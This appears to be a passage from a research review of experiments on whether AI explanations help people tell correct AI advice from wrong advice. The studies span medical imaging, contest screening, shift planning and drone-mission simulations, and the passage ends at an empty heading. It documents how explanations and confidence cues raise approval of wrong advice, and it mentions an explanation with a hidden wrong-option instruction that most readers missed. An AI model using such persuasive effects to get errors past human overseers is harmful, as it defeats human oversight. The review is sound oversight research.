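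Cohen's team suggests another reason why explanations helped on LSAT questions but not on puzzles. LSAT questions and their explanations are both verbal, whereas readers have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Both suggestions fit the verifiability account, but the experiments also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

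Students' ratings did not consistently match their accuracy across the two tasks. On LSAT questions, they rated ChatGPT-5's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, which was consistent with their accuracy. On puzzles, they rated the probabilities highest on all three, but they were not reliably more accurate with the probabilities than in any other condition.

### Agreement as a reason to approve

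In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations made participants more likely to agree with correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode wrong advice. The margin of error allows for overriding to have fallen from 40% to roughly 32%, or risen to 44%, so explanations could still have meaningfully increased wrong approvals.

The experiment also tested a second kind of disclosure. The AI, GPT-5.1, had judged each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half the participants also saw the two separate ones. The team expected people to grow suspicious when the verdict from the photographs differed from the verdict from the specifications.

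When the two verdicts matched, people who saw both agreed with right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). These rates correspond to a fall in discrimination (d′) from 0.23 to 0.17 and in c from −0.43 to −0.76. Seeing both verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted.

The team chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts matched. A match was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, yet people treated it as confirmation. Since both verdicts came from the same model, they could also share the same mistake. The team didn't tell participants what a match or a conflict meant, or give them feedback from which they could learn it. People might have made better use of conflicts if conflicts had predicted errors and participants had known this.

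Participants were also poor at choosing when to override the AI. They rejected its advice on 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those rejections replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Advice can change how ready people are to decide, even when it comes without an explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model that the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

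In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat that used wrong answers prepared in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, people answered 28% of questions correctly without AI and 10% with access to it. They also rated their confidence in each answer, and the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

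Financial incentives made people more careful, but those who saw AI advice were still much less likely to say "I don't know". In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". In the final experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it would on an approval screen. Without money at stake, people said "I don't know" in 35% of responses when they had no AI advice and 1% when they did. With money at stake, they said it in 39% and 7% of responses, respectively. The incentives also raised the accuracy of people who saw the advice from 7% to 14%.

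These experiments show that an answer on the screen can stop people from recognising that they don't know enough to decide. An overseer who does recognise this might veto an action to allow time for checking. The experiments compared advice with no advice, so they can't show what an explanation would add. Nearly all of the advice was wrong, so they also can't measure how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

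### Whether participants read the explanations

One possible objection to the disappointing results is that participants hardly read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found good evidence of this by accident. Online participants predicted whether students would drop out of university. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In part of the study, one explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

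The AI's suggestion matched every participant's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them. They took about four times as long with a text explanation as with no explanation, so they didn't ignore the text entirely. People who took longer were no more accurate, but they may have been facing harder cases.

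Skimming can't fully account for the results of the other experiments. If people had ignored the explanations altogether, their agreement with the AI would not have risen. Marusich and colleagues made their text appear gradually, and Mishra and colleagues made people view each car for at least 20 seconds. Neither experiment found that explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. But people can wait 20 seconds without reading anything, and neither team tracked what participants looked at.

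### Long runs of similar decisions

Another objection is that a person who has just judged 40 reviews may accept the AI's answers out of boredom, and would perhaps take more care over a single important decision. To test this, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*) asked 47 people to work out the professions described in 50 short biographies, with or without highlights. The AI was wrong about one biography in five. Some people did all 50 in one sitting, while others did five at a time with at least an hour between sessions.

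People became less careful as they worked. They spent less time on each biography, and in most groups their acceptance of the AI's wrong answers rose by around 13 percentage points between the first five biographies and the last five. Splitting the work into short sessions didn't help, as people in short sessions accepted wrong answers at least as often as those who did everything in one sitting. Among people in short sessions, acceptance of wrong answers rose over time with highlights and fell slightly without them. The team had hoped for the opposite, but with so few participants this could easily be noise.

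The experiment is inconclusive. Participants complained about having ten separate sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome. The increase over time could also come from growing trust in the AI, which would happen in real work too.

The objection applies more to estimates of how much people overrely on AI than to estimates of what explanations change. People with and without explanations go through equally long series, so boredom alone can't explain a difference between them. But boredom could hide a benefit if people read explanations carefully at first and then stop. Short experiments show little sign of this. Explanations had no clear effect on accuracy over ten visual puzzles, a large effect over ten LSAT questions, and a small effect over 16 cars. The type of task appears to matter more than the length of the series. Some oversight jobs, such as reviewing security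 alerts overnight, also consist of long runs of similar decisions, so long experiments are more realistic for those jobs.

### Pooled results

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that explanations add little to accuracy on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). If scores varied from person to person as much as they did in the used-car experiment, that would be a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 3.5.

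Results vary widely around the average. On the same conversion, the team estimates that another such experiment might find anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 9. The team also counted some confidence scores as explanations, so the average does not reflect explanations alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI explanations made no significant difference, and the team suggests that researchers give them less attention. This finding is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways.

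People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People who scored 81% alone at identifying birds reached 90% with the AI's help. People who scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with help, which was below the AI's own score. The team's explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

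The most recent of the three, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covered 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer's team used. It compared AI advice with and without explanations across 7,706 participants and found that explanations improved task performance slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

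All three meta-analyses pool overall performance, so an average near zero could conceal fewer wrong vetoes and more wrong approvals. Thirteen comparisons with separate results for right and wrong advice divide as follows:

| Wrong approvals with explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|
| More | Beer reviews and LSAT questions (Bansal and colleagues); incomes and course results (Marusich and colleagues) |
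| No clear change | Car prices (Mishra and colleagues); visual puzzles, twice (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*); biographies (Zhang and colleagues); small and medium mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) |
| Fewer | Book reviews (Bansal and colleagues); LSAT questions (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*); large mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) |

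Explanations increased wrong approvals in four comparisons, made no clear difference in six and reduced them in three. This count is rough and doesn't come from a systematic review. The four increases come from analyses without significance tests, and several experiments in the middle row were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The LSAT result in the bottom row relies on recovery, which measures wrong approvals only indirectly. An earlier experiment in which 200 people read biographies doesn't fit any row, because highlights reduced wrong approvals only on the easy biographies.

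The evidence that explanations help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones is strongest for large mazes and for the LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's explanations. In both, the screen showed everything people needed to check the AI's answer, and the explanation made checking easier. People judging incomes, course results or car prices couldn't check the answer this way, because a few facts about a person or a car don't determine it, however well the AI explains its reasoning.

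## Experiments with doctors, expert evaluators and other professionals

Experiments only partly support the idea that professionals benefit more than the public from an AI's explanations. Expertise seems to make people harder to mislead, but explanations have rarely helped even experts catch more of an AI's mistakes. There are two reasons to expect a larger benefit. Professionals can compare the AI's reason with their training, while members of the public often know too little to spot a wrong recommendation, even when it comes with a reason. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people who are better than the AI at a task gain most from its help, which suggests that professionals should get more out of its explanations too.

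### Clinicians given biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is badly flawed. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each read short cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

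Two cases came without AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard AI, and three with predictions from an AI that the team had deliberately biased. One biased version rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the prediction. With the biased AI, these areas could have little to do with the disease, which should have warned the clinicians.

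Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. This difference of about two points in the biased AI's effect could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps might have prevented more than half of the loss of accuracy or made it a quarter worse, but they did not prevent all of it.

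Most of these clinicians did not specialize in reading X-rays, but specialists may not gain much from heatmaps either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

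A heatmap highlights an area of an image but doesn't show how the AI interpreted it. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the lower left lung, the AI's reason for the diagnosis could be good or bad. According to the verifiability account, the heatmap therefore gives a doctor little to confirm.

### Written reasons and heatmaps for chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations, which convey more. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. For every X-ray, an AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each person judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a sentence or so of text, and 20 with both.

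Three experienced radiologists had checked whether each AI finding was right and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An AI can describe a cloudy patch in a lung accurately but draw the wrong diagnosis from it, or reach the right diagnosis but describe the image badly.

Averaged over all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when the team separated right advice from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. The clearest harm compared with no explanation came when the advice was wrong but its text was largely correct, and people were about ten points more likely to agree with the AI.

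Text had the opposite effect when the AI was right but described the image poorly. People were then 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, because they agreed with the AI anyway. Overall, they agreed with 67.3% of the advice that came with text and an average of 63.8% of the other advice. These results fit a lower criterion (c), so the written explanations seem to have done more to make these readers agree with the AI than to help them judge whether it was right.

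Combining heatmaps with text helped when right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. People were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the quality of the advice, the combination seemed to lower accuracy (p = .06), and heatmaps alone lowered it by 4.9 points. This pattern is close to the thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, in which highlights help people only because they look sensible when the answer is right. Making explanations more accurate for both right and wrong advice would remove that sign of whether the advice is right.

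The participants didn't notice that the text explanations were misleading them. More than three-quarters ranked the system with text first or second out of four, and they thought it was more accurate than the system with heatmaps, although the same AI made all the predictions. They also didn't skip the text, since they took 42.8 seconds per X-ray with it and 36.0 seconds with no explanation.

Kayser and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes the results more credible, but they made many comparisons and most of the differences only just reached significance. They deliberately recruited people who could read chest X-rays but were not specialists, and their main results don't separate doctors from students. The experiment shows that medical training alone doesn't stop people from being misled by a convincing text, but not whether radiologists would be misled too.

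### Annotated brain scans

The best evidence that explanations help professionals comes from a trial in which 125 doctors and trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on head scans (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*). Each person read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Fifty of the participants were radiologists and 75 were novices, and the AI was right on 80% of cases (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*).

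Annotations made people more willing to accept correct advice and improved their diagnoses, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. People who rejected correct advice were often unsure of their own reading. In total, rejecting correct advice reduced accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. Part of that difference may come from the mix of cases, because an AI that is right on 40 scans and wrong on 10 gives people four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice.

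In the main published result, reported by Yesil, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct annotated AI advice as with no AI. An improvement of that size would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. But the figure covers only cases in which the AI was right, and it includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it can't show how much the annotations added or what effect they had when the AI was wrong.

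Still, a benefit from annotations is plausible. A mark on a scan shows the doctor where to look, and a doctor who looks there can often see the blood. In this respect, an annotation is more like the highlighted route through a maze than like a heatmap. But annotations mostly help doctors check the bleeds that the AI reports. If the AI overlooks a bleed, it has nothing to mark, and the doctor has to search the whole scan as before. Annotations also didn't save time, so the doctors apparently used them to look more closely.

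### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Written reasons have helped specialists in at least one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from scans and a short description of the patient. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, and typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a short answer with little or no reasoning, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

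Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The team concluded that such reasons help doctors to find and correct the AI's errors. Its figures on how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's suggest a different explanation:

| Form of advice | AI right | Gain over no AI | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
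|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. When radiologists saw step-by-step reasons, they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often as when they saw the short answer. They accepted a larger share of its correct diagnoses. There were also more correct diagnoses to accept, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. Discrimination (d′) may have improved a little, but any improvement came from rejecting fewer correct diagnoses.

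The team tried to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of more accurate AI advice. After adjusting for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, they still found that radiologists did better with step-by-step reasons than with the short answer. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant on cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three forms. On those cases, the radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasons and about 90% with the short answer. This comparison leaves out many of the hardest cases, so it may understate the benefit.

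The ranked list produced far more wrong approvals than either of the other forms. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diseases makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. This seems at odds with the experiment on LSAT questions, in which students did best when ChatGPT-5 commented on every option. One difference is that the right answer to an LSAT question is always among the options. GPT-4's list of five omitted the right diagnosis in a fifth of cases, and doctors couldn't discover the omission by comparing the listed diseases.

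Like the car buyers, all groups of radiologists were less accurate than the AI alone.

### Screening entries to an innovation contest

Unlike medical diagnoses, many professional decisions, such as which grant application to fund, have no correct answer that eventually comes to light. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment on such decisions at MIT Solve, a programme that runs contests for ventures with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real entries to its 2024 challenge on health equity, deciding whether each should go on to the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each entry. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with only the recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written reason.

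The reviewers made 3,002 decisions, according to a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). The researchers compared each decision with the verdict of an expert panel, so a "wrong" rejection was one that the panel disagreed with. The panel had four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the newest draft by the technology consultancy Okoone. Nobody knows whether the rejected ventures would have succeeded, and four people may share tastes that other competent reviewers don't.

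By that standard, recommendations alone improved reviewers' decisions in the newest draft, but recommendations with written reasons did not. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that written reasons made reviewers especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection. Reviewers who saw written reasons turned down substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced, and let through fewer that it would have rejected.

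This change did not show up in the overall rate of agreement. According to Okoone, reviewers agreed with about 75% of the AI's recommendations whether or not they saw reasons for them. Reviewers who never saw the recommendations made the same choice as the AI 54% of the time.

The drafts differ on whether giving reasons made decisions worse than giving the recommendation alone. In the 2025 version, reviewers with AI outperformed those without it whether or not they saw reasons, and the reasons brought no further improvement. In the newest version, the reasons cancelled the benefit of the recommendation. Both versions support the conclusion that written reasons did not improve decisions, but only the newest supports the stronger claim that they made decisions worse.

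An earlier draft may help explain why the reasons persuaded people. Some of the contest's criteria were factual and others were matters of judgment. Reviewers followed the AI's rejections on matters of judgment 12 points more often when it gave a reason, but reasons made no measurable difference to how often they followed its rejections on factual grounds. Reviewers can look up whether a proposal meets a factual requirement, but they have no comparable way to check an opinion.

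The same draft also used mouse clicks as a sign of how closely reviewers engaged with the AI's advice. Reviewers who clicked more on its factual grounds for rejection overrode it more often, particularly when they had written reasons. Closer reading may have exposed weak arguments, but because the researchers didn't control how much anyone clicked, it is equally possible that reviewers who already disagreed were looking for evidence to support their view.

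### Ward managers' attention

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used eye-tracking glasses to record what professionals looked at, a less crude measure of checking than mouse clicks. The 16 participants, all from a German hospital, were 12 ward managers or assistant managers who regularly planned shifts and four nurses. A prototype suggested six changes to a month's shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with explanations and once without. The explanations were only a few words long, for example that a change would reduce overstaffing.

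With explanations, participants spent more of their viewing time on the AI's suggestions (24%, up from 19%) and less on the shift plan itself (65%, down from 73%), where they could see whether a change made sense. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But participants accepted about as many of the six suggestions with explanations (4.50 on average) as without them (4.44), and they were equally confident in their decisions.

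Checking less while accepting suggestions at the same rate could be good or bad. If the explanations contained what planners would have found in the plan anyway, planners saved effort without making worse decisions. If planners took the stated benefit on trust, they would not notice when a suggestion solved one problem but caused another. We can't tell which happened, because nobody scored the suggestions as right or wrong. The shift in attention also may not mean that planners checked less. Explanations add text to read, which raises the share of time spent on the suggestions even if people check the plan as thoroughly as before. Average time spent on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the drop was not reliable.

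Another part of the experiment showed that people who know their job well can still misread an AI's output. The prototype drew shaded bands around its forecasts to show how uncertain they were. Participants were very good at identifying the days when they had to change the staffing, but they did badly when asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, even though a short text explained the bands.

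### Experts and novices compared

Researchers need to give experts and novices the same advice to isolate the effect of expertise. Xu, Hu and colleagues did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), where 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI. The AI was right on about four in five images. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

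Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The team also tested 623 members of the public on an easier task, telling melanoma from harmless moles. In that test, written explanations increased the damage done by wrong advice from 14.6 points to 21.1. Xu and colleagues conclude that lay people use explanations to form a belief, while doctors use them to test one they already hold.

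The doctors' resistance is less impressive than it sounds, because they were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left little room for their accuracy to fall. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have made a wrong approval without becoming less accurate. The doctors also ignored much of the AI's good advice. With its help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, far below the AI's own accuracy. They were more willing to add its suggestion to their list of three possible diagnoses, which contained the right one about 60% of the time. This pattern looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than skill at spotting the AI's mistakes.

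The team counted people as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, which would include a student who ignored the AI but didn't recognise the disease. Some of the difference between students and doctors may therefore reflect knowledge of skin conditions rather than willingness to defer. The distinction may not matter much for an overseer, since a person who can't recognise the right answer will struggle to veto the wrong one for good reasons.

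Adding written explanations to AI predictions did not improve doctors' accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with a prediction and a written explanation, and by about 26 points with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations than without any AI, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.08. This could help when unsure doctors can ask a colleague.

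Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first, as an overseer normally does. Among doctors given written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, the largest such increase for any type of explanation. The eight groups had only about 19 doctors each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Still, doctors who resist the AI's diagnosis after making their own may not resist it on an approval screen, where they would see it first.

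Two other experiments found less difference between experts and novices. An earlier draft of the MIT Solve study reported that the AI's recommendations and reasons affected experts and volunteers in the same way. However, the researchers counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, which doesn't guarantee that they knew much about health care. Yesil reports that radiologists and novices in the brain-scan trial both had trouble judging when to rely on the AI. Novices found the annotations more useful than radiologists did.

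The comparisons suggest that expertise protects people when it gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's. A doctor who recognises a rash can reject a fluent argument for another disease. An experienced contest reviewer may be as easily persuaded as a volunteer, because someone can know how a contest works without knowing whether a proposal is promising.

None of these experiments involved security analysts. Like the doctors, analysts have specialised knowledge, but a radiologist can see the whole scan, while an analyst who receives an explained alert may have only the AI's summary of the evidence. Analysts are closer to the contest reviewers in another respect, because they may never learn whether a blocked transfer was a theft. A useful experiment would give analysts real past alerts whose causes investigators later established, and vary both the explanation and access to the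 underlying logs. Comparing senior analysts with trainees would show whether experience helps when analysts can't see the evidence themselves.

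## Simulated control of uncrewed vehicles

The most consistent evidence that explanations can make approval more accurate comes from simulations of uncrewed vehicles, such as drones and robot boats. In a series of experiments, mostly at the University of Western Australia, an automated adviser recommended a vehicle for a mission and a person accepted or rejected the recommendation. People were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice when the screen showed how the adviser had reached it. They approved more correct recommendations than they did without the explanation, but about as many incorrect ones.

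### The task

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave each participant 200 missions. In each mission, a map shows a search area and two vehicles that could go there by air, land or water. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, how easily outsiders would spot it and fuel use. Lower scores are better. Each score has a weight in the mission, such as 80% for time and 10% for each of the others.

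The map also shows conditions such as rain or traffic, with a number for how much each would change a score. Only conditions on a vehicle's path affect its score. The adviser uses all this to propose one vehicle as Plan A. The participant then has 25 seconds to choose Plan A or the other vehicle, Plan B. Giving no answer counts as a mistake, not as approval. After each mission, participants learn whether they and the adviser were right.

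The adviser's wrong advice comes from overlooking a condition or miscalculating its effect. On some missions it makes such an error but the error is too small to change the answer, so participants can't succeed by rejecting every proposal with a visible error.

### Three levels of transparency

In human-factors research, transparency means how much an interface shows of an automated system's aims, reasoning and predicted results. Many experimenters divide it into three levels, following a model the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Level 1 covers the system's aims, level 2 covers its reasoning, and level 3 covers its predicted results and how certain they are. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, explain that the model builds on a theory that people understand a changing situation by noticing what is there, working out what it means and predicting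 what will happen next.

Suppose that time carries 80% of the weight in a mission. A drone would arrive in 20 minutes and a ground vehicle in 30, but a thunderstorm on the drone's path adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. The adviser mistakenly adds only 4 minutes and proposes the drone. The screens would look roughly like this:

| Level | Screen | What the participant sees |
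|---|---|---|
| 1: aims | Low transparency | A table of the three scores, with the largest row for time because it matters most |
| 2: reasoning | Medium transparency | The same table, with the drone marked "better" on time, and bars showing the adviser's final figures of 24 and 30 minutes |
| 3: projected results | High transparency | All of the above, plus a thunderstorm symbol and "+4" above the drone's bar |

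The map shows the correct figure of 14 minutes on all three screens. With the low screen, participants must do the whole calculation themselves. With the medium screen, they must add 14 to 20 and notice that the drone's bar should read 34. With the high screen, they only have to compare "+4" with "+14". If the adviser had overlooked the storm altogether, the storm's symbol would be missing from the bar. The high screen therefore makes the adviser's mistakes much easier to find without adding any facts about the mission.

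### More right approvals, but no fewer wrong ones

In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each did 100 missions with the low screen and 100 with the high one. The adviser was right 75% of the time. Students accepted right advice 86% of the time with the low screen and 91% with the high one, and accepted wrong advice 28% and 27% of the time, respectively. Their d′ was higher with the high screen (2.15, compared with 1.81), and their c was lower (−0.39, compared with −0.25).

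The students got better at telling right advice from wrong, but they also became more inclined to approve, so their rate of wrong approvals stayed about the same. If their inclination to approve (c) had not changed, the same rise in sensitivity (d′) would have cut wrong approvals by about a fifth.

One possible reason is that the high screen corrected the students' arithmetic. A student who miscalculated with the low screen might reject a sound proposal, and the adviser's worked figures on the high screen would prevent that. When the adviser was wrong, its figures looked just as tidy, and students had to compare them with the map to find the error. They don't seem to have run out of time, since correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average with the high screen and 11.7 with the low one.

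These rates give an overall accuracy of about 82.5% with the low screen and 86.5% with the high one. The students had scored about 83% in practice missions without the adviser. On this rough comparison, the adviser, which was right 75% of the time, helped them only when they could see its calculations.

About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. They accepted both correct and wrong advice more often when the adviser was highly confident. They accepted 36% of wrong advice when it was highly confident and 26% when it was somewhat confident. The confidence labels changed how readily students accepted advice (c) but did not improve their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (d′).

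An earlier paper, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), compared the medium and high screens. The 193 participants, from the university and the local community, had up to 60 seconds for each of 120 missions. They also had to say whether the adviser's information was accurate. Accepting right advice counted as correct only if the participant answered this second question correctly too. By that standard, participants correctly accepted right advice 88% of the time with the medium screen and 94% with the high one. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice did not change. The high screen made the second question easier, so part of the gain may have come from better answers to that question rather than from more approvals.

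The benefit is less reliable than these two experiments suggest. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two more experiments with an adviser that was right 80% of the time. In the first, 73 students saw low and high screens in random order and had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared. They accepted more right advice with the high screen, but d′ did not improve and c fell from −0.30 to −0.48. In the second, 88 students saw each type of screen in a separate block of 50 missions. The overall effect on d′ was again not significant, but in the last block, students who saw the high screen had a higher d′ than those who saw the low screen.

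| Experiment | Participants | Advice right | Time limit | Screens compared | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | At least 65% or 90% | 60 s | Medium and high | 88% to 94% (stricter measure) | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | 75% | 25 s | Low and high | 86% to 91% | 28% to 27% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first | 73 | 80% | 24 s | Low and high | 88% to 92% | No clear change |
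| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second | 88 | 80% | 30 s | Low and high | Higher | No clear change |

The team then pooled six of its experiments, including the two with disappointing results. On average, more transparency raised d′ and made people faster, more trusting, more inclined to agree and more likely to accept right advice. It did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. The pooled result is fairly convincing for this task, but all six experiments used much the same screens and came from one research group.

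Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested whether the displayed calculations help by themselves or only alongside a recommendation. Their 142 students did half of the missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and half without. They had up to 60 seconds per mission. One group saw no calculations, one saw the medium display and one saw the high display.

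Among students who received recommendations, those who also saw calculations chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, significantly more often than those who didn't. They did better than the adviser alone and better than students who saw the same calculations without a recommendation (86%), unlike the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Without recommendations, the calculations made no significant difference. But the team's direct test found no sign that the benefit of calculations depended on having a recommendation (p = .28), so the experiment doesn't show that calculations help only when they accompany advice.

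Students were slightly better at spotting inaccurate calculations without a recommendation (94% compared with 93%), but the difference is too small to matter much in practice. The team takes it as a sign that people examine information more closely when they have to reach their own answer.

### Less checking

An explanation can save effort without improving decisions. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could pay to check the automated adviser's proposals with a calculator. When the adviser was more transparent, participants checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

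As with the ward managers who looked less at the shift plan, the display may have spared participants needless checks, or they may have taken more on trust. Average accuracy can't show which of these happened.

Participants used the calculator more and rejected more wrong advice when mistakes carried a larger penalty. This supports the cost-benefit account, in which people check when it seems worth the effort. However, Tatasciore and colleagues also penalized some mistakes more than others in the first of their two 2025 experiments, and found no effect on accuracy or on how often students asked for the high screen.

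Those experiments included missions on which students could choose the screen. Students chose the high one only about 41% of the time, even though choosing it carried no penalty and it appeared at once. In the experiment where students rated how hard each mission looked, they chose it more often for the harder ones, which suggests that reading it felt like effort. Letting students choose did not make their decisions more accurate than giving everyone the same screen.

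An adviser's good record also seems to discourage checking. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with the high screen accepted 35% of wrong advice from the more reliable adviser and 24% from the less reliable one, although the errors were equally visible. This evidence fits rational deference but is only suggestive, because the effect of reliability did not clearly differ between the medium and high screens.

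Asking people to be careful may not help them use automated advice better. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants got a message whenever their trust in the adviser was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display. This feedback did not improve their use of the advice, but more transparency did.

### How much reasoning to show

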